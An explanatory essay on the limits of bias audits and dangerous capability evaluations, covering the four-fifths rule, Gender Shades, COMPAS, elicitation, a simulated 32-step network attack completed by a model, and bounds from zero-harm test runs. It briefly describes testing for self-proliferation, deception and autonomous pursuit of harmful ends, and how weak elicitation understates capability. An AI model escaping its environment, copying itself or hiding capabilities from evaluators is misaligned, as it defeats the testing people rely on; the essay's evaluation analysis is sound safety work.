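# Finding harm and certifying its absence: what AI bias audits and dangerous capability evaluations can prove

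## What bias audits and capability evaluations test and report

Bias audits and dangerous capability evaluations test whether AI systems could do harm. A bias audit tests whether a system, such as software that ranks job applicants, treats or affects demographic groups differently. A dangerous capability evaluation tests, usually before release, whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon.

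A bias audit or capability evaluation can end in a finding of harm, meaning that the testers observed a disparity, a harmful output or a dangerous capability. It can also end in a negative finding, meaning that they observed none of these or that the system stayed below a threshold. A threshold is a level of disparity or capability, fixed in advance, at which a rule or policy requires action. Bias audits are best known for findings of harm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) mentions the well-known studies of criminal justice algorithms and facial recognition. Capability evaluations often matter most when the finding is negative, because the developer can then argue that the model is safe to release.

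That difference is only in what each typically reports. Auditors have also cleared hiring tools, and capability evaluators have also found dangers, so the difficulty of proving absence applies to a cleared hiring tool as well as to a model that failed a hacking test. Biology evaluations have produced both kinds of result. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model (one near the leading edge of capability) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, in which researchers found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

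### How a bias audit works

The auditor begins by choosing the system, the groups to compare and the outcome to measure, such as getting an interview. These choices affect what the audit finds. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Its rules define the groups by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. But as Cen and Alur note, the rules leave open whether the auditor should examine only the tool or the whole hiring process. Even if a tool scores men and women alike, the recruiters who read its scores could treat them differently.

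The city's rules require historical data, meaning records of the tool in actual use. They allow test data, such as synthetic applications, only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. They also bar the auditor from guessing anyone's race or sex, so applicants who did not report theirs are left out of the comparison. This can reduce a large pool of applicants to a small one.

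The auditor uses the data to compute each group's selection rate, the share of its members who got the outcome. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under this rule, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

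Mondaq's *EEOC's Guidance On Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a worked example from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. An employer gives a personality test to 80 White and 40 Black applicants, and 48 White and 12 Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 48/80 = 60% and 12/40 = 30%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 30/60 = 0.5, far below the rule's threshold of 0.8. If 20 Black applicants had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the rule would not have flagged the test, even though the selection rates would still have differed by ten percentage points. With 19, the ratio would have been 0.79, so in a group this small, one applicant can change the result.

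Selection rates can also be compared by their difference instead of their ratio. Cen and Alur define statistical parity as requiring that two groups' selection rates differ by no more than a set tolerance. The choice of measure matters when few people are selected. Selection rates of 3% and 2% differ by only one percentage point, but their impact ratio is 0.67.

The auditor's last step is to report the gap, and New York requires a public summary. A gap alone doesn't show that an employer broke the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal statute on job discrimination, lets an employer keep a procedure with a disproportionate effect if the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* quotes the agency's caution that it might not accept a ratio above 0.8, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, as enough to show that a procedure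 is lawful.

The rule may soon lose its federal standing. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), on October 16, 2026 the EEOC sent the White House for review a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version of the 1978 guidelines, which likely include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. Current obligations generally stand until the EEOC publishes the final rule and it takes effect. Liability for disparate impact would remain after the withdrawal because it comes from Title VII itself.

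### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

Dangerous capability evaluations are newer than bias audits. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the programme when very few tests addressed extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which covers a model's ability to escape its environment, earn money and run further copies of AI systems. The paper distinguishes what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. It proposes a heuristic that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

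Google published early results from dangerous capability evaluations in its technical report *Gemini* (2023). In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini models for risks in persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. By July 2026, *ANCHOR*, a paper on automated auditing of AI agents, described such evaluations as central to understanding catastrophic risk from AI.

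*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, evaluates dangerous capabilities. The evaluators start from a threat model, a concrete account of who might use the AI model, for what, and how much damage they could do. A useful threat model includes what the attacker already has. CSIS gives the example that an AI model may explain uranium enrichment but can't supply the centrifuges.

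Next the developer sets a threshold, the level of capability at which that kind of misuse could occur, and ties it to a score on a suite of tasks. Nobody can run the real attack as a test, so the tasks are safe or cheap proxies. For hacking, evaluators often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. How well these proxies match real attacks is a constant worry. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, observe that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set. Its score may not predict how well it would do in a real attack, where the problems don't come from the set.

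The evaluators then use prompting, tools and training to try to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. It is easy to do too little of this and miss a capability the model already has. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to reason step by step, could significantly improve its performance.

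Finally, the developer compares the score with the threshold and decides whether and how to release the model. If the model reaches the threshold, the options include monitoring users, restricting access, tightening security around the model and withholding it. If the model falls short, the developer typically argues that it lacks the capability to cause the harm, so nothing further is necessary. Shah and colleagues describe making this "inability argument" as the usual purpose of the evaluations at Google DeepMind. The argument can serve as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

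In Google's 2023 results, the strongest Gemini models solved various entry-level hacking challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. On self-proliferation, the testers did not find the agents close to succeeding on most of the tasks. This careful wording describes what the testers saw, and "most" leaves open the possibility that the agents did better on some tasks.

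### Why presence is easier to prove than absence

One sound instance proves the existence claim that a system does X, but the universal claim that it never does X also covers every case nobody tested.

A model is capable of a task if at least one combination of prompt, tools and effort lets it succeed, and incapable only if every combination fails. Evaluators who try fifty combinations without success have shown only that those fifty don't work. Barnett and Thiergart describe a success as setting a lower bound on what the model can do, and a failure as setting no upper bound.

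On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. In a project called Naptime, Google's security team Project Zero then tested the same model with different scaffolding, the software that runs a model and gives it tools. The model now exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several, so the first score had understated what it could do by a factor of twenty.

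A success that comes from a grading error or a leaked answer does not prove that the model has the capability. Even a real success on one task shows only that the model can do that task, under those conditions, at least once.

To prove a disparity between groups, a bias audit has to measure a gap over enough people, because parity concerns averages. One rejected applicant is not a disparity. Other requirements do concern single cases. Cen and Alur give the example of a cap on the worst output a system produces over some set of inputs, which a single output beyond the cap violates.

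Because bias audits measure averages, auditors can also work with a closed set of cases, which capability evaluators rarely have. An auditor with complete records can count every applicant from last year and calculate that year's impact ratio exactly. A ratio of 0.95 would be a conclusive negative finding for that year, but weaker evidence about next year's applicants or about the tool after an update.

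For misuse, the universal claim may not have to cover everything a model could do. Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators need to cover only what human attackers could get out of the model, so a team that is reliably better at elicitation than any attacker could in principle vouch for it. They doubt that current evaluations come near this standard. They see no such shortcut for a system that might pursue harmful ends by itself, since it might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, similarly argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance, because the possible inputs and outputs of a capable system are effectively unbounded.

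If capable testers try hard to elicit a capability and fail, their negative finding is evidence that the model lacks it. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if the model lacks the capability than if it has it. For this reason, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) weighs a clean run and a single observed harm separately.

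### Proof, permission and burden

Arguments about test results often confuse what a result proves, what people take it to permit, and who had to produce it. In the EEOC's example, the numbers prove a disparity among 120 applicants. Whether the employer may keep using the personality test depends on Title VII and on whether the test is job-related. Legal rules, not selection rates, determine who has to show that it is job-related.

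When a model scores below a dangerous capability threshold, the score proves only that these testers, using these methods, did not get the model to reach it. Company policy then allows the model to be released without extra safeguards, though a different policy could have required more. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that too much faith in evaluation results could lead developers to deploy risky models "under a false sense of security".

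A false positive is a finding of harm in a system that does not have the problem, and a false certification is a finding of no harm in a system that does. The separate name is useful because in statistics a "false positive" means wrongly rejecting whatever the tester presumed at the start. If the tester presumed that the system was harmful, a false certification would also be a "false positive" in that sense.

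Cen and Alur show how an auditor's starting presumption changes the burden of proof, even when the data and the requirement stay the same. The auditor may presume that a system complies with a requirement and look for evidence strong enough to reject that presumption, or presume that it does not comply and wait for evidence strong enough to show that it does. The burden of proof determines who must supply evidence, to what standard, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Under a presumption of compliance, thin evidence leaves the system cleared, so its provider has little reason to hand over more. Under a presumption of noncompliance, thin evidence counts against the provider, who then has a strong reason to disclose more.

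Local Law 144 requires a "statistically significant" audit without stating which presumption applies. As Cen and Alur point out, a significance test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm one. If the auditor presumes compliance and the hiring tool does comply, no amount of data will properly produce the significant result the rules require.

Navaie argues that for AI safety the burden of proof should fall heavily on whoever claims that a system is safe, because some possible harms are irreversible. This argument rests on how serious a mistake could be, so it would hold even if the absence of harm were as easy to prove as its presence.

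## What a finding of harm proves and what it leaves open

Harm may be easier to prove than its absence, but even a sound finding of harm proves only that a problem existed under the conditions of the test. The same test often can't show how common the problem is, what causes it or how much damage it does. The best-known audit of face-analysis software is a good example, because researchers and companies have argued in detail over what it proved.

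### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label the face in a photograph as male or female. Most people in two existing sets of test photographs had lighter skin (79.6% and 86.2%), so a good average score could hide poor results for people with darker skin. The researchers therefore built a new set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type instead of race because skin colour varies widely within a racial group and racial categories differ between countries.

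They ran the test in April and May 2017. Each product mislabelled these shares of the faces:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Chance can't explain gaps this wide. IBM's error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men differed by 34 percentage points. The set included about 270 darker-skinned women, and in a sample that size, random variation would typically move an error rate like IBM's by no more than about six points either way.

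The table doesn't show how often the products made errors in ordinary use. Members of six parliaments are not a random sample of any company's customers, and in their official photographs they usually face the camera in steady light. Buolamwini and Gebru expected error rates to be higher on everyday pictures, which is a reasonable guess, but they left it for future work to test.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poor image quality could explain the errors. The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, but the South African photographs were of comparable quality to the European ones and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. On those 437 South African photographs, the error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, much the same as in the full set. This makes image quality an unlikely main cause, although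 some of the groups compared were small (only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women). Buolamwini and Gebru also cautioned that skin colour itself might not fully explain the errors. Darker skin could go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data. The companies' documentation didn't describe that data, so outsiders couldn't check this.

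*Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (Buolamwini, 2019), written testimony to a US House committee, cited error rates as high as 47% for some darker-skinned women. That figure is higher than the original paper's because it comes from splitting the women by individual skin type. Finer splits can expose a problem that an average hides, but each group contains fewer people, and with enough groups one will look bad by chance unless the auditor corrects for the number of comparisons. Here, darker-skinned women as a whole already had a large error rate, so the disparity doesn't depend on the 47%. The testimony also gave the maximum error rate for lighter-skinned men as 0.08%, where the original paper had 0.8%. This is presumably a slip, and a reader would have to check the paper to catch it.

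### The retest and Amazon's objection

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 on new versions of the same three products, and added products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The original three products' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. VentureBeat gave Microsoft's new rate as 1.5%, while IBM's was still about 17%. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.37% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. Neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

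Bad publicity may have made the first three companies improve, since all three released new versions within seven months of the original audit, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The researchers had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos, so they couldn't compare rates of improvement. One vendor's representative told MIT News in February 2018 that his company had been working on its new model for "roughly eight to nine months" and that the model wasn't specifically a response to the paper, although the company had used Buolamwini's benchmark to address her questions. The researchers had sent the companies the paper only in December 2017, so this company began the work before anyone there had read the results, even if the results later influenced it.

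The retest also used the same 1,270 photographs. The companies didn't have the set, but the first paper contained enough detail for them to rebuild it and tune their products to it. A lower error rate on these faces is good evidence of improvement on similar photographs, but weaker evidence of improvement on others.

Amazon disputed the finding about its product, Rekognition. Matt Wood of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, argued in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the researchers had tested the wrong function. They had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender. Police look for suspects with facial recognition, which matches a face against other faces. The technology policy think tank ITIF complained in *Note to Press* (2019) that almost all the press coverage had confused the two.

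The critics were right that mistaking a woman for a man is a different error from mistaking her for another person. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini replied that every system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that police can use gender labels to narrow a search. Her reply gives a reason to care about mislabelled gender but no evidence about false matches.

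That evidence came later in 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. In one-to-one matching, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for Caucasian faces, depending on the algorithm. NIST regularly found the highest rates among African-American women. So people who had inferred from mislabelled gender that face matching was biased were right about much of the industry, though they had reasoned badly. NIST's results don't show how Amazon's Rekognition performed, and Wood had explained that nobody could download it to test it outside Amazon's cloud. All of these measurements now describe old software, and IBM shut down its service and left the market in 2020.

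Wood's second complaint was that the researchers hadn't stated what confidence cut-off they used. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon recommended that police act only on matches scoring at least 99%. A cut-off can change a result a great deal. When IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test, it counted only answers with a confidence above 99% and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. The retest found 16.97%, but the researchers had counted whichever label the software rated more likely. Both figures could be accurate, though IBM's applies only to customers who discard every answer below the cut-off.

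Many customers may not do that. A sheriff's office that used Rekognition told the news site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold, though it later added that it treated matches only as leads. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a similar argument over an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) test in which Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have used the 99% setting, and the ACLU answered that it had used 80% because that was the default. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that auditors should test systems as people actually use them, which seems right if the claim is about harm in practice. Amazon's complaint about disclosure is still valid, because a reader can't interpret an error rate without knowing the setting used.

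Finally, Wood pointed out that Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018. Amazon tested the new version on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in the accuracy of its gender labels. The retest can't be evidence about software that came out three months later. Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to the new version, and she objected that Amazon had disclosed too little about its images for anyone to assess the result. Amazon had also sorted people by ethnicity instead of skin type, so a group's average could have hidden poor results for its darkest-skinned members.

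Amazon also reported no false matches at the 99% setting when it compared parliamentary photographs with a million other faces, but it didn't report how many true matches the system missed at that setting. A high cut-off usually avoids false matches but misses more true ones. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that 26 researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, publicly rejected Amazon's response.

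The retest may have understated the problem because it left out any face that a product failed to detect. Buolamwini has herself criticised other studies for reporting results only on the faces that software detected.

Finding a disparity also doesn't show how to fix it safely. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that a well-meant audit can harm the people it is supposed to protect. IBM, for example, responded to the limitations Gender Shades exposed by assembling a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in a face recognition dataset.

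### COMPAS and the choice of fairness measure

In her testimony Buolamwini also cited a "false-positive facial identification rate" of 91% for the police in South Wales. This is the share of the system's matches that were wrong. If the cameras scanned a large crowd, the system could still have wrongly matched only a tiny share of innocent passers-by. Both rates have the number of wrong matches as the numerator, but the first divides it by all the system's matches and the second by all the innocent people scanned. A famous dispute about bias in criminal justice centers on the same distinction.

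In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article about COMPAS, a tool that a company called Northpointe sold to courts to score defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up which of them faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

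Northpointe answered that a score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score went on to reoffend, so a judge would have had no reason to read the score differently for the two groups.

Both sides had their sums right. ProPublica started from the people who did not reoffend and asked how many had high scores. Northpointe started from the people with high scores and asked how many reoffended. These measures can disagree whenever the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who reoffend. An invented example with two groups of 1,000 makes this easier to see:

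| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People with a high score | 500 | 200 |
| High score, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| High score, but don't reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Northpointe's measure: share of high scorers who reoffend | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| ProPublica's measure: share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

The tool gives a high score to 60% of reoffenders in both groups, and a high score indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in each. Yet people in Group A who would never reoffend are four times as likely to get a high score as those in Group B.

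Suppose the designers tried to remove that difference by raising Group B's false alarm rate to 40%. Then 320 of its 800 non-reoffenders would have high scores, along with the same 120 reoffenders. Only 120 of the 440 high scorers, or 27%, would reoffend, so a high score would indicate a quite different chance of reoffending in each group.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relationship in 2017:

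false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and TPR (true positive rate) is the share of reoffenders who have high scores. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool raises no false alarms. In the Broward County data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so no tool that raised false alarms could have had the same PPV, TPR and false positive rate for both groups.

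Whether COMPAS was biased therefore depends on which measure matters. A defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to care about ProPublica's, because it describes his risk of being mislabeled. A judge deciding what to make of a score will care more about Northpointe's. The formula doesn't show which measure to use, but it implies that auditors should pick one, and defend the choice, before they see the data. Otherwise a tool's critics and defenders can each report whichever measure supports their side.

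Both measures also rely on records of new charges, which are only a proxy for new crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, the base rates are distorted, and so is everything calculated from them.

An unequal error rate in the scores also doesn't show how many people spent longer in jail because of it. Vecchione and colleagues cite research in which judges followed the recommendations of such tools inconsistently, which could shrink a disparity or add a new one. They also point out that an audit usually covers only a small part of a decision process, so it can understate harm. They mention a review of more than 100 field studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which recorded who was offered the job. Most of the others ended at the invitation to interview, and the reviewers found substantial further discrimination after that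 point.

### A successful attack on a simulated network

Capability evaluators have less to dispute when choosing a measure, since a model either completes a task or doesn't. Their difficulty is in inferring what a model could do in the real world from its success on a test task. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development, did so in 6 of 10.

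The seven failures in April don't weaken the proof that the model could carry out this attack on this network. They do matter for estimating how reliable the model is, but ten attempts are too few to estimate that well. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six in ten. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but the apparent doubling between April and May is weak evidence of it. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this wide would still have a probability of about 0.37 under Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples.

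A modest success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can easily try again. An attacker with a 30% chance each time would have an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. This calculation is fair for a practice network, because the evaluators restore the network after each attempt. At a real company, a failed first attempt could alert the security staff, who might close the route before the second.

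AISI cautioned that its simulation had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that it did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The designers had also built in a route to the goal, whereas a particular real network may have no such route, or a much shorter one. How far the result applies to real networks therefore depends on the target. A small firm where nobody watches the logs may closely resemble the simulation, while a bank with a round-the-clock security team probably doesn't. Limits like these restrict which targets the finding shows to be at risk. They don't cast doubt on the ability the model demonstrated, although people often discount capability findings because of them.

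To estimate the damage, an analyst would also need to know who can get access to the model, whether its safeguards would stop them, and what they could do with a network once they controlled it. This information has to come from outside the simulation, and some of it can come from real incidents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools to assist their cyber operations. Incidents are also limited as evidence, because each one proves that something happened but not how often it happens. According to the report, harm from scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI is well documented, but systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited.

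## Calculating what a negative finding rules out

A negative finding limits how common a harm can plausibly be, though it can't prove that the harm never happens. Anyone who knows the number of trials can calculate the limit.

### Zero harmful outputs in n trials

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a fraction p of prompts of a certain kind, and evaluators try n of them. Each prompt has a probability of 1 − p of getting a harmless response. If the prompts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances on another, the probability that all n get harmless responses is (1 − p)^n.

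The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a run with no harmful outputs would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse, has 520 prompts. If a model responds harmfully to none of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%, or about one prompt in 174. At any higher rate, the evaluators would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response.

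The bound can be approximated in one's head. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. For 520 prompts this "rule of three" gives 0.58%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in a 1983 article. According to Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, the article stressed that observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated the rule for surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. They recommended it for more than 30 cases, since the approximation is rough below that.

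Capability evaluations often use few trials because long tasks are expensive to run. The UK AI Security Institute gave each model ten attempts at its simulated network attack. Ten failures would still have been compatible with a success rate as high as 26% (the rule of three gives 30%).

Whether a bound is low enough depends on what the evaluators are willing to tolerate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports a check for false alarms on 20 components with no real signal. None crossed the detection threshold, so the upper limit on the false alarm rate was 13.9%. This was below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance, so the protocol's verdict was "safety confirmed". The same result would have failed with a tolerance of 10%. The paper adds that the limit applies only to the kinds of component it sampled. Similarly, a bound from 520 AdvBench prompts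 applies only to prompts like AdvBench's, and users or attackers may write quite different ones.

The expression (1 − p)^n also gives the probability of false certification. If a model really does have harm rate p, this is the chance that the evaluators see no harm anyway:

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
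| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

So 520 prompts will almost certainly expose a harm that occurs once in a hundred prompts but miss one that occurs once in ten thousand. The rarer harm could still matter a great deal, because a service that handled a million such prompts a day would produce a hundred harmful responses.

Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies this arithmetic to eight widely used test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 items. The July 2026 version gives the requirement as 298 prompts to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%. The exact solution is 298.07, and 298 prompts leave a 5.004% chance, so a revision of the paper corrects the figure to 299. The error has no practical importance, but the formula is simple enough for readers to check such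 figures themselves. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 the requirement is 2,995 prompts, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 29,956.

Treating an upper bound as an estimate can be misleading. Suppose one model produces no harm in 50 prompts and another produces none in 5,000. The upper bounds on their harm rates are about 6% and 0.06%, but this doesn't show that the first model is a hundred times as dangerous, because the only known difference is the number of prompts tested. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this point about comparing medical treatments, and also warns that combining several bounds can give an overly pessimistic result. If a model shows no harm in ten categories, with 520 prompts each, adding the ten bounds suggests a combined rate of up to 5.7%. The proper 95% bound on the sum of the ten rates is still about 0.58%, because finding no harm in any category would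 be very improbable if the rates added up to much more than that.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* takes the objection further. It argues that cautious-looking bounds can backfire when used in later decisions, and that analysts should instead state their prior beliefs and update them on the data. The prior matters a lot when the count is zero. After no harms in 520 prompts, two standard "uninformative" priors give expected harm rates of 0.19% and 0.10%, a twofold difference due entirely to the choice of prior. This Bayesian approach seems right in principle for a decision about release, but the bound has the practical advantage that a developer and its critics can agree on it without agreeing on a prior.

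### How far a negative finding should change the odds

If a test is more likely to report harm in a harmful system than in a harmless one, a negative result is some evidence that the system is harmless, because the test is less likely to give that result when the system is harmful. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is true only when the test is no more likely to report harm in a harmful system than in a harmless one. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio.

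Kaur compares a harm rate of p with a rate of half that, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. At the higher rate, each prompt passes without harm with probability 1 − p. At the lower rate, the probability is 1 − p/2. The likelihood ratio of n harmless outputs, in favour of the lower rate, is therefore

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n

(Kaur inverts the fraction, so her ratios are below 1 where these are above it.) With 520 prompts, and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 13.7. Someone who started with even odds between the two rates should now be 93% confident in the lower one. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is only 1.3, and the same person should be about 56% confident. The ratio is smaller for the second pair, even though the test and its result are the same, because the evaluators would probably have seen no harm at either rate.

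Now suppose there is exactly one harmful output among the 520. That output is twice as probable at the higher rate, while each of the 519 harmless ones is slightly more probable at the lower rate. In favour of the higher rate, the likelihood ratio is 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n − 1). For several pairs of rates, the two possible results compare as follows:

| Rates compared | No harm in 520 prompts | One harm in 520 prompts |
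|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or half that | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 or half that | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 1 in 750 or half that | 1.4 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.4 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 1 in 1,000 or half that | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 or half that | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

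Kaur calls the rate at which a negative finding and a single observed harm are equally strong evidence the crossing rate. A negative finding is the stronger evidence only above this rate. When one rate is half the other, the crossing rate for n prompts is approximately ln 2 / n, or 0.693/n, which for 520 prompts is 0.13%, or one in 750. A larger test lowers the crossing rate, to about 7 in a million with 100,000 prompts.

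This result is correct and should put an end to the slogan, but it is easy to overinterpret. At the crossing rate, a clean result and one observed harm are both weak evidence, since either changes the odds by a factor of only 1.4. At rates above about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, one harm in 520 is evidence for the lower rate. At a harm rate of 1%, the evaluators would have expected about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one is mildly reassuring. Kaur's finding that a clean result at this rate carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed harm (on a logarithmic scale) therefore compares a reassuring result with a slightly less reassuring one.

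The comparison also concerns only how often the harm occurs. If the question is whether a model can produce a particular output at all, one reproduced example settles it, barring a grading error. Kaur seems to go too far in adding that a negative finding is almost worthless on this question, however many prompts the evaluators try. If a capable model would reveal the capability on one benchmark prompt in a thousand, 5,000 prompts without a success would favour incapability by about 149 to 1. Her claim holds if the benchmark's prompts would almost never elicit the capability, which is a real possibility when eliciting it takes skill.

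Kaur draws two theorems from the formula. Suppose the evaluators can afford at most N independent prompts and want a negative finding to change the odds by at least a factor F. When comparing a rate with half that rate, the lowest harm rate at which they can achieve this is approximately

2 × ln F / N

The first theorem is that evaluators can run enough prompts to test for any harm more common than this, and the second is that they can't for any rarer harm. For a factor of 10, they need 458 prompts for a harm with a rate of 1 in 100, 4,602 for 1 in 1,000 and 46,049 for 1 in 10,000. Even for a factor of only 2, 100,000 prompts are not enough for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. How large a factor is enough depends on how bad a mistaken release would be compared with a needless delay.

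Nobody has good measurements of the rates of chemical or biological misuse, so Kaur doesn't claim that they fall below that limit. The second theorem applies only if a harm is that rare, in which case a larger benchmark of the same type won't help and developers need some other kind of evidence.

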